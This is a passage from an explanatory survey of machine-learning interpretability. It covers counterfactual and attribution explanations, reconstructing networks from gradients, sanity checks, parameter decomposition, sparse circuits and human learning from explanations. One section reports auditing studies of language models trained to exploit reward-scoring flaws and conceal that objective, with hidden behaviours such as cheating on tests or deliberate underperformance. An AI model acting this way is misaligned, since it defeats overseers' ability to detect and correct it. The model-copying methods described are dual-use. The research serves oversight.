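The deduction works only if "nearest" refers to ordinary straight-line distance. If the bank considers only changes in income, it will tell the applicant that an income just above 0.53 would have been enough. This gives one point on the line but not its slope. A second counterfactual, that lowering only the debt to just below 0.1 would also have been enough, gives a second point and so determines the slope. A looser statement, that an income of 0.6 would have been enough, shows only that the line lies between incomes of 0.4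 and 0.6 at the applicant's current level of debt.

*Anchor rules* state a condition that practically guarantees the model's output. A condition is an anchor for an applicant if the applicant meets it and the model gives the same answer to nearly everyone else who does, for instance at least 95% of them. The algorithm adds conditions one at a time and tests each candidate rule on a sample of people who satisfy it, so it needs only g and a population to sample from.

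For the applicant at (0.4, 0.3), the rule "income is at most 0.5" is enough to predict rejection. If income and debt are distributed uniformly and independently between 0 and 3, the model rejects 98.6% of the people who meet this condition. An ideal learner who reads the rule can predict almost every decision about people with incomes up to 0.5, but learns little about anybody else. The learner also can't tell whether the model uses debt, because a model that ignored debt and rejected everyone with an income up to 0.5 would lead to the same rule.

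The bank could also show similar past cases with the model's decisions. Suppose its records contain the approved applicants (2, 1) and (2, 2.2) and the rejected applicant (0.5, 1). The rejected applicant is the nearest to (0.4, 0.3). An ideal learner who sees this case can rule out every line that would have approved that person, but infinitely many lines remain.

Explanations by similar cases depend only on g and the records if the program compares inputs, but some programs compare the values of a network's hidden units instead. If a program does this in the two-unit loan network, the case most similar to (0.4, 0.3) is the approved applicant at (2, 2.2), because both have scores close to zero. Making h₁ ten times larger, as in the earlier example with 30, −20 and −10, doesn't change any score, but it moves the approved applicants much further away, so the most similar case becomes the rejected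 applicant at (0.5, 1).

Another approach uses *influence functions* to identify the training records that most affected a prediction. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, that this usually requires access to the training process as well as the model.

### Rebuilding a network from its gradients

A linear model is easy for the ideal learner to work out, because its feature weights are the same for every applicant. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) asked how much explanations reveal about a neural network, and counted how many gradients someone would need to copy it. They had in mind a company that wants to explain its decisions but keep its model secret.

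Their theory covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer:

g(x) = w₁·max(0, A₁·x) + … + w_h·max(0, A_h·x)

Each of the h hidden units has a list of incoming weights Aᵢ and one outgoing weight wᵢ. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide the input space into regions. The gradient is constant within a region because the same units are on throughout. Crossing unit i's boundary switches that unit on or off, which adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient or subtracts it.

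Suppose the bank penalises high debts by subtracting 4·max(0, debt − 1) from the loan score. The gradient is then (3, −2) for debts below 1 and (3, −6) for debts above 1. Somebody who finds different gradients at debts of 0.5 and 2 can try 1.25, get (3, −6) again, and conclude that the change lies between 0.5 and 1.25. Repeated halving narrows the interval around 1. Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives (0, −4), so the hidden unit responds only to debt and lowers the score by four points for each unit of debt above 1.

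Milli and colleagues' algorithm searches in this way along a random straight line through the space of inputs. When it finds two very close points with different gradients, it subtracts one gradient from the other and stores the difference. It repeats the search until it has found all h units. The differences don't show which side of the boundary each unit is active on, so the algorithm then takes the network's output at 2h chosen points and solves 2h equations to find out.

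With high probability, the copy computes exactly the same function as the original. Making the copy takes O(h log h) queries, regardless of the number of inputs, d. Somebody who could see only outputs would need a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to d times h, because each query would return one number instead of d.

The proof assumes that no unit's incoming weights are a combination of the other units' weights. The two-unit loan network breaks this condition, because the weights of h₂ are those of h₁ with the signs reversed. The algorithm would find the same gradient, (3, −2), everywhere, so it would have no boundary to search for. Gradients can't reveal hidden units whose effects cancel out in g.

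Milli and colleagues also tried a simpler method on more realistic networks. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or objects in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Then they trained copies to match either the originals' outputs alone or both their outputs and their gradients. The table shows roughly how many queries the copies needed to perform well.

| Original network | Gradients and outputs | Outputs alone |
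|---|---|---|
| One layer, digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional, digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional, photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

The advantage was smaller for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Milli and colleagues also tested *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, and found that this smoothing made practically no difference.

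These ratios look less surprising given how much information a gradient contains. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so each gradient has 784 numbers, and the one-layer network has 784 weights. As in the loan model, one gradient and one output are enough to calculate all the weights. Milli and colleagues also measured how often the copy classified images correctly, not how often it agreed with the original, so a copy can score well without matching the original's errors.

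Oksuz and colleagues review 13 studies of model copying. In one of them, Miura and colleagues used gradients to train a copy with 2.5 million queries, when reaching the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 without gradients had taken 20 million. Counterfactuals also work well for copying. Aïvodji and colleagues used them to train a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in a census dataset after 1,000 queries. Wang and colleagues also requested the counterfactual of each counterfactual, to get points on both sides of the decision boundary. Khouna and colleagues used counterfactuals to reconstruct the exact function of decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions.

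LIME and SHAP explanations also helped in copying models, though mostly small ones. A method by Oksuz and colleagues closely copied a simple model of breast cancer data with at most 100 queries. Explanations of individual pixels, however, did not help in copying image classifiers.

These results show at most what people could learn from explanations, and they are weak evidence about what people do learn. The copying programs store every number exactly, collect explanations for many inputs and usually have information about the type of network they are copying. When Milli and colleagues tried to copy a VGG11 network with a ResNet-18, gradients helped very little. A person who sees one gradient as a coloured picture has far less information, and may remember only that the bright patch was on the animal's head.

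### What a single attribution leaves open

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP, each fit a linear function to the model around one input. They do this by minimising the average mismatch between the function and the model over altered versions of that input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and how they measure the mismatch. Gradients correspond to tiny random changes, integrated gradients to shrinking the whole input towards zero, and LIME and SHAP to deleting features.

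So these attributions are local approximations of the function, even when computing them requires reading the parameters. Han and colleagues proved that if the model isn't linear, no such approximation is good everywhere. However well it fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error any linear function can achieve across all inputs.

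They also tested the methods on a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 facts about it. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients were best at identifying features one could set to zero with little effect, while gradients were better at identifying features one could change slightly with little effect. A person who wants to predict the model's answer to a changed input therefore needs to know which kind of change the explanation describes.

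*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that one local explanation of a complex model supports no definite conclusion about the model's function without a guarantee that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby. A model with a gradient of (3, −2) at one applicant could still bend sharply just beyond that point. The ideal learner could rule this out for the loan model only by knowing in advance that the model was linear.

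*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a stronger result about attributions that satisfy two conditions, completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

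Three hypothetical lenders consider only income and give a score of 0 to anyone without any. At the first lender, the score rises by half a point per unit of income. At the second, it rises to 1 at an income of 1 and then stays flat. At the third, it rises to 2 at an income of 1 and then falls by one point per unit. All three give an applicant with an income of 2 a score of 1, so with a baseline of 0, the attribution for income must be 1 in every case by completeness. Yet a little more income would raise this applicant's score at the first lender, leave it unchanged at the second and lower it at the third.

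According to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, such cases exist for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, provided the models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. Suppose somebody uses an attribution to judge whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Their lowest chance of being right across models where it rises, plus their lowest chance across models where it falls, is at most 1, which is the total they would get by tossing a coin.

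The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might work better on the networks people train in practice. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

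They recommend that people with a specific question about a model's behaviour query the model directly. For example, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output, and to detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. A program can easily run that many queries, though doing it by hand would be tedious.

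Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies to someone who gets one attribution and has to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. It is consistent with Milli and colleagues' result, because copying a network requires gradients from many inputs and an assumption about the network's form.

Explanations run into different problems when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, remain stable across equally good models, and rank every pair of features. For example, the models with parameters 3, −2, −1 and 1, 2, −1 agree about all the bank's usual applicants, but the first puts more weight on income and the second on debt. Any ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave the order of income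 and debt undecided.

### Testing explanations by changing the parameters

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for every input should get identical attributions, a requirement they call *implementation invariance*. Training may arrive by chance at either of two sets of parameters for the same function, and they think the credit each input receives should not depend on which one it reaches. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy the requirement.

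Two other popular methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), can give different scores to the same input feature in two networks that compute the same function. They pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it at each layer according to fixed rules, so the result depends on how the network arranges its calculation. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes a case in which two implementations of one function received very different scores.

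Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a list of requirements. Others found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives corrected versions of the claim. The dispute was about which method to choose among those that depend only on g, so it didn't undermine implementation invariance.

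Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) seem to ask for the opposite in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they say that an explanation should be sensitive to the model's parameters if people will use it to find faults in the model. To test for this sensitivity, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the explanations before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels.

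Randomising the network's layers greatly changed the gradients and the maps from *Grad-CAM*, which uses gradients to highlight whole regions of an image. But *guided backpropagation*, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same picture of a bird however many layers were randomised. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using a trained model. So a picture can look like a sensible explanation and reveal almost nothing about either θ or g.

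With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several layers were randomised, but the positive and negative signs no longer matched the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the image shows through because the method multiplies gradients by the input. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work found integrated gradients pass the test if the comparison accounts for the signs.

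The two demands are compatible because they concern different changes to the parameters. Implementation invariance applies when the parameters change but the function stays the same, whereas randomising the weights changes the function too. The gradient meets both demands. Replacing the loan model's formula with the two-unit network would leave its gradient at (3, −2), while changing the formula's parameters from 3, −2 and −1 to −1, 0.5 and 2 would change the gradient to (−1, 0.5).

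DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT's results change when the model's weights are randomised. Passing this randomisation test is therefore not evidence that an explanation reveals anything about the model's parameters beyond what its input-output behaviour already determines.

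Critics have also questioned how much the randomisation test shows about g. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. Binder and colleagues pointed out that pure noise scores very well on the test, because no two noise images resemble each other.

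They also argued that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, changing the upper layers can't make that surface affect the output. In their own test, they blurred parts of an image and measured how the output changed. Guided backpropagation and LRP predicted these changes better than gradients and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done badly on the randomisation test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats randomisation tests as a minimum requirement and notes that an explanation can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

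Equivalent networks also cause problems for explanations of the parameters themselves. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines *parameter gradients*, which measure the effect of changing a weight instead of an input. Engineers use them to decide, for example, which weights they can remove from a network. The two-unit loan network shows how such decisions can go wrong. For the applicant at (2, 2.2), the score changes at a rate of 2 with respect to the income weight inside h₁, but only 0.6 with respect to the unit's outgoing weight. After the tenfold rescaling of h₁, these rates become 0.2 and 6, so the less important weight becomes the more important one although the function is the same.

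## What a neural network's weights and internal computations can tell people

A loan officer can read the bank's three parameters in a few seconds. A very small language model can have 67 million parameters, and reading them at one per second would take more than two years. The reader would also learn little, because reordering and rescaling the parameters can change most of the numbers without changing any of the model's answers. To learn from a network's weights, people need a much shorter description of them. Researchers have tried to produce one by splitting the weights of trained networks into simpler parts, and by training new networks that have few connections.

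### Splitting the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of memory, and it used gradients to estimate which parts mattered. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used much smaller parts and tested more directly which ones mattered, by removing parts at random and checking whether the output changed. They tried the method on toy models whose workings they already knew.

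The two-unit loan network is small enough to show the steps. These are the weights going into its hidden units, with the constants in the last column:

| | Income | Debt | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| h₂ | −3 | 2 | 1 |

The method first writes each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent computes one weighted sum of its inputs and passes multiples of the result to the next units. Here, subcomponent A could contain the first row and subcomponent B the second, each with zeros in the other row.

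Next, a small additional network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each input. The estimate, c, is 0 if removing the subcomponent would not change the output, and 1 if the output fully depends on it. For approved applicants, h₂ is zero, so c should be 1 for A and 0 for B. For rejected applicants, it should be the reverse.

To test these estimates, the program multiplies every subcomponent by

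m = c + (1 − c)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and runs the network with the altered weights. A subcomponent with c = 1 stays as it is, while one with c = 0 can shrink by any amount. The applicant at (2, 1) has a score of 3, so h₂ becomes max(0, −3m). This is zero whatever m is, which means that B really is unimportant for this applicant.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates together. It penalises subcomponents that don't add up to the original weights, and changes in the output when the program shrinks subcomponents with low estimated importance. It also penalises high values of c, because otherwise every subcomponent could be rated important.

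The random combinations are meant to catch false parts. Suppose a decomposition of the loan network includes two extra subcomponents, one that adds five times the debt to h₁ and another that subtracts the same amount. The weights still add up correctly, and removing both leaves every score unchanged. But removing only one changes the scores of approved applicants, so c must be high for both, and a decomposition without them has a lower penalty.

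*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. One could invent a separate part for every training input that produces the right output for that input alone. Like a list of past loan decisions, this decomposition would reproduce the network's outputs without containing any information about how the network works. Randomly removing parts rules it out, because parts invented for other inputs then often stay switched on and spoil the output.

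They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, after making two changes. Their program now searches for the most damaging ways to shrink subcomponents, as well as shrinking them at random. It also penalises subcomponents used for many inputs. In the loan network, a single subcomponent could replace both A and B, since the second row of weights is the first with its signs reversed. Each applicant's calculation would need one subcomponent either way, but the extra penalty favours keeping A and B separate, which separates the calculation for approved applicants from the one for rejected applicants.

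The result was about 10,000 working subcomponents. On average, the model needs 205 of them to process each *token* (a word or part of a word). Many have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to the word "it". Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model judge how coherent these roles were overall, so their scores don't show how much people would understand.

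They checked faithfulness by running the model with different selections of subcomponents and measuring how well it predicted text. The last column shows the point in training at which the original model had the same error.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
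| Only those with c above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents add up to nearly the original model, but the supposedly important ones alone match it much less closely. A harder test searched for damaging combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents and found some whose removal ruins the output. On a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, where 0 means identical, the altered model was 0.83 away from the original after 20 search steps and 40 away after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, because the search can exploit random noise in parts the model barely uses, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

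The length of an explanation depends heavily on which test it has to pass. After an opening angle bracket and the text "u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 55%. An explanation of this prediction needed only 14 subcomponents to give the right answer with everything else switched off, but it failed completely when it also had to survive the search for damaging removals. An explanation that passed both tests contained 158. A person could remember 14 parts much more easily than 158, but they give a very incomplete account of the computation. Even the longer explanation shows only how strongly the parts influence each other, and nobody could calculate the output from it without the model.

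Knowing what a model's parts do can help people change it. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, and it mostly did. Conventional retraining on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other text less. They chose this case because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons, so most edits would probably be harder.

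### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, until only about one in a thousand was left in their sparsest models. Each unit in such a network is connected to only a few others, so a person can follow the connections.

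They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do it. To remove a unit, the program froze it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In an early layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head (a part that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The network then outputs the matching closing mark. Most people could learn this description in a few minutes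 and would then know what the network does with quotation marks and how it does it.

Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits could do their tasks with the rest of the network frozen, and that deleting a circuit severely damaged the full network's performance on the task. They consider these checks imperfect because freezing a unit at its average doesn't fully test what it contributes. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

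Sparse networks are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the best models. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse network's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to print a single mark where a double one belonged. They call these results preliminary.

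Circuits in ordinary language models are harder to learn from. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with two to four billion parameters. When they built the circuits from large components, each task used mostly the same components in every example. But removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they found the circuits. A person who learned one of these circuits would therefore know little about how the model does that particular task. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in at least half of the examples, so a person who learned the circuit for one example would know little about the next.

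### Predicting what activates a unit

Many explanations of a network's internals describe one unit at a time. How strongly a unit responds depends on the input, so each unit has its own input-output function. Experimenters can test whether people predict this function correctly, just as they do for a whole model. A person who passes such a test has learned how an internal part of the network behaves, but not what that part's weights are.

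The best-known experiments use image classifiers, and the explanation is often a *feature visualization*, a synthetic image that a program has adjusted until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked participants which of two places in a photograph would change the unit's activation more if a square covered it. This task is a counterfactual simulation of a single unit. Neither online participants nor experts did better with feature visualizations than with simple alternatives, such as photographs that strongly activate the unit.

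Zimmermann also worked on a larger experiment, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which covered 80 units in each of nine models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 83% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 80% for the network ViT-B/32, and more capable models were not easier to understand.

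But participants can do better than chance at this task without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task after replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which contain almost no information about what the unit responds to. Guessing would give 50%, but participants still got 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because the weakly activating images helped them rule out one of the options. Measured against these baselines, participants gained more from the explanations of ViT-B/32 than from those of ResNet-50, which reverses the original order of the two models.

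Colin and colleagues designed a task without this shortcut. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Participants saw a synthetic image for one feature and nine photographs with the active regions marked, then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. The typical score ranged from 71 to 86 across the six models, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. People can therefore learn quite a lot about such features, but they are poor judges of how much they have learned. When they described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking task.

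These features are also only one way to divide up a network's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes, so they don't by themselves determine what the network's mechanisms are. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) raises a similar problem for feature visualizations. A person may read a unit's visualization correctly, but there is always another possible unit for which the same way of reading gives the wrong answer.

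Knowing what activates a unit is also not enough to predict the model's output. In the loan network, somebody could know exactly which applicants activate h₁ without knowing whether h₁ counts for or against a loan. Barez and colleagues recommend showing people explanations of a model's components and asking them to predict its behaviour on new inputs. They warn that such studies are expensive and that participants' expertise can distort the results.

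*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a study that comes close to this. Participants had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic. They used a table of the model's features to look for ones associated with the label "Sports" or with the model's mistakes. The exploration was open-ended, so the study shows how people use such descriptions but doesn't measure how well they can predict the label of a new article afterwards.

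### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An exercise at Anthropic tested whether access to a model's internals helps people discover what is wrong with it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rewards models during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective; the fourth team did not.

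This result provides little evidence about the value of the weights alone, because every team that had them also had the training data. Some of that data consisted of documents about the behaviour the teams were looking for, and a team could search these without learning anything about how the model works. With the weights, people can also run the model in unusual ways, such as making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Anything a team learns from such a message comes from the model's behaviour. Differences in skill or luck could also easily have affected the outcome, since there were only four teams and one model.

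Sheshadri and colleagues compared these kinds of access more systematically, but with an AI agent instead of the human teams. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave the agent various tools, none of which showed it the training data. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool, which uses only inputs and outputs, gave the model many varied text openings to continue and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

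Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. In one case, features from a sparse autoencoder helped the agent discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone. However, two tools that used only the model's outputs succeeded in 15 of 16.

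People might make better use of internal evidence than this agent did. When the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another exercise, in which people had to identify models that deliberately performed badly, and seeing only the models' behaviour was not enough.

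### Inputs that nobody has tested

One argument for studying a network's internals is that behavioural tests cover only the inputs somebody has tried, while an understanding of how the network works should also apply to new ones. For example, one of Gao and colleagues' sparse networks had to end a list in Python code with one closing bracket, or two if the list was inside another list. Its circuit gives each opening bracket a value, averages these values over all the tokens so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

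Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a simple list with one averages 0.1, so the network closes both correctly. After twenty tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the network closes it with only one bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list can make the network close the list with two brackets, since two opening brackets in twelve tokens average about 0.17.

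The real network made both kinds of mistake, as Gao and colleagues had expected from the circuit. Ordinary networks of similar ability, whose weights nobody had examined, also made mistakes on long lists. Someone who had only seen the network handle short lists correctly would have had no reason to expect these mistakes.

Internal evidence can also distinguish models that behave identically on familiar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognise balanced strings of parentheses. In the training examples, a string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify almost every familiar string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting the parentheses. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "))((",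 which the models had never seen.

On the new strings, some models followed the nesting rule, others counted parentheses, and a few used only the first symbol. All of them had been at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their answers to those strings could hardly have revealed which rule each one followed. But models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings if they had attention heads that, on familiar strings, picked out the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, similarly used internal evidence to predict whether a language model would still answer correctly when the questions changed.

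Many of the attention heads were a sign that a model followed the nesting rule, but did not carry out the rule themselves. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in models with the more common type of head, the models followed the rule *more* often on new strings. Li and colleagues had to test many models on the new strings to find out how reliable the sign was.

A more general objection is that researchers also check descriptions of a network's internals against its behaviour, usually on a limited range of inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) asks what happens if an internal variable plays its supposed role only on the inputs that researchers used to find it. *Position* (2026) warns of an "illusion of understanding" when researchers test an explanation only on the kind of data it came from. This problem occurred in the parentheses models,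 where disabling attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on new ones. A quarter of the more common heads also consistently attended to different places on the new strings.

The objection is right that a description of a network's internals can't establish its own accuracy. Only the complete weights determine the output for every input, and any description short enough for a person to remember leaves something out. Méloux and colleagues, who found many valid accounts of one tiny network, mention that explanations could be required only to predict well or to let people control the model. By that standard, Gao and colleagues' circuit did better than a record of past outputs, because they could use it to choose new inputs and predict what would go wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues had a smaller success of the same kind.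 They noticed that their language model's search for an opening angle bracket didn't seem to depend on the comma after "u", wondered whether the model would also predict a closing bracket directly after "u", and found that it did. The researchers' prediction came from a few of the 158 subcomponents in their explanation, and working through all of them would be too much for most people.

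## How people generalise from an explanation: inferring weights or matching cases

A loan officer who has seen explanations of a bank model's decisions about ten applicants must still guess what the model will do with the eleventh. There are two main accounts of how people do this. In one, the officer uses the ten cases to infer a few hidden quantities, such as the weights of income and debt, and then calculates the answer for the new applicant. The officer has then learned something like the model's parameters. In the other, the officer remembers the cases and expects the new applicant to get the same answer as similar ones. This gives the officer a sample of the model's input-output function and a sense of which inputs are alike.

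### Rules, exemplars and a model that covers both

Psychologists have studied this question with simple tasks in which people see pairs of numbers, such as the dose of a drug and its effect, and then predict the effects of new doses. According to rule accounts of this *function learning*, people settle on a type of formula, often a straight line, and estimate its parameters. According to exemplar accounts, people store the pairs and predict the effect of a new dose from the effects of the most similar stored doses.

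Exemplar accounts need a measure of similarity, and many use a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. As *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) explains, the law says that people's tendency to extend a property from one thing to another falls off, usually exponentially, with the distance d between the two things:

similarity = e^(−k·d)

Here k sets how steeply similarity falls as psychological distance grows. That distance is how different the two things seem to the person, so two loan officers may disagree about which applicants are close.

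Suppose two officers have seen the scores of three applicants: 3 for (2, 1), 0.6 for (2, 2.2) and −0.4 for (0.4, 0.3). One officer assumes that the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, and solves three equations to get weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of −1. The other predicts each new score by averaging the three remembered scores (k = 3), weighted by similarity, which is measured by ordinary distance on the chart.

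| New applicant | Bank's score | Score from inferred weights | Score from similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2.3) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| (3, 5) | −2 | −2 | 0.7 |

Matching cases gives the right decision for the first two applicants but the wrong one for the applicant with unusually high debt. Inferring weights does better only because the officer guessed the right type of formula. If the bank also subtracted four points for each unit of debt above 1, an officer who had learned the weights from people with small debts would calculate 0.6 for the applicant at (2, 2.2) and expect an approval. The real score would be −4.2, a rejection. Somebody who remembered that the bank had rejected a person at (2, 2) would correctly expect this without knowing about the penalty.

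Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues argued in *A Rational Model of Function Learning* (2015) that one mathematical model covers both accounts. It is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the output for a new input x from n remembered inputs:

prediction = α₁·k(x, x₁) + … + αₙ·k(x, xₙ)

The function k, known as the kernel, measures how alike two inputs are, and the learner chooses the numbers α to fit the remembered outputs. With a kernel that fades with distance, the learner is matching cases. But suppose the kernel is

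k(x, xᵢ) = income·incomeᵢ + debt·debtᵢ + 1

The sum then simplifies to one number times income, plus another times debt, plus a constant. For the three applicants above, these numbers are 3, −2 and −1. A learner could therefore store either the three applicants or the three parameters and make the same predictions. Lucas and colleagues' learner is initially biased strongly towards rising straight lines, and turns to other shapes if the data don't fit a rising line.

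It is harder to tell whether people infer weights or match cases than it first seems. An officer who correctly predicts a rejection for the applicant at (3, 5) probably expects the score to follow a straight-line trend, but may have stored that trend as remembered cases rather than as weights.

Even when an explanation states the weights, people still have to use them to predict the AI's answer. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) presents a computer model of how people use explanations, based on strategies that emerged in a preliminary study. People who saw weights either roughly calculated the total or relied on an intuitive sense of how much each feature mattered. The computer model adjusts this sense after every trial in which the person learns the AI's real prediction. People who saw if-then rules checked the attributes against their thresholds one at a time. Each strategy produces evidence for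 one answer or the other, and the computer model converts its strength into a probability of each answer and an expected time. So a person who knows the bank's weights should have little trouble with the applicant at (2, 1), whose score is 3, but may well get the applicant at (2, 2.2) wrong, because that score, 0.6, is close to zero.

### Expecting the model to agree with oneself

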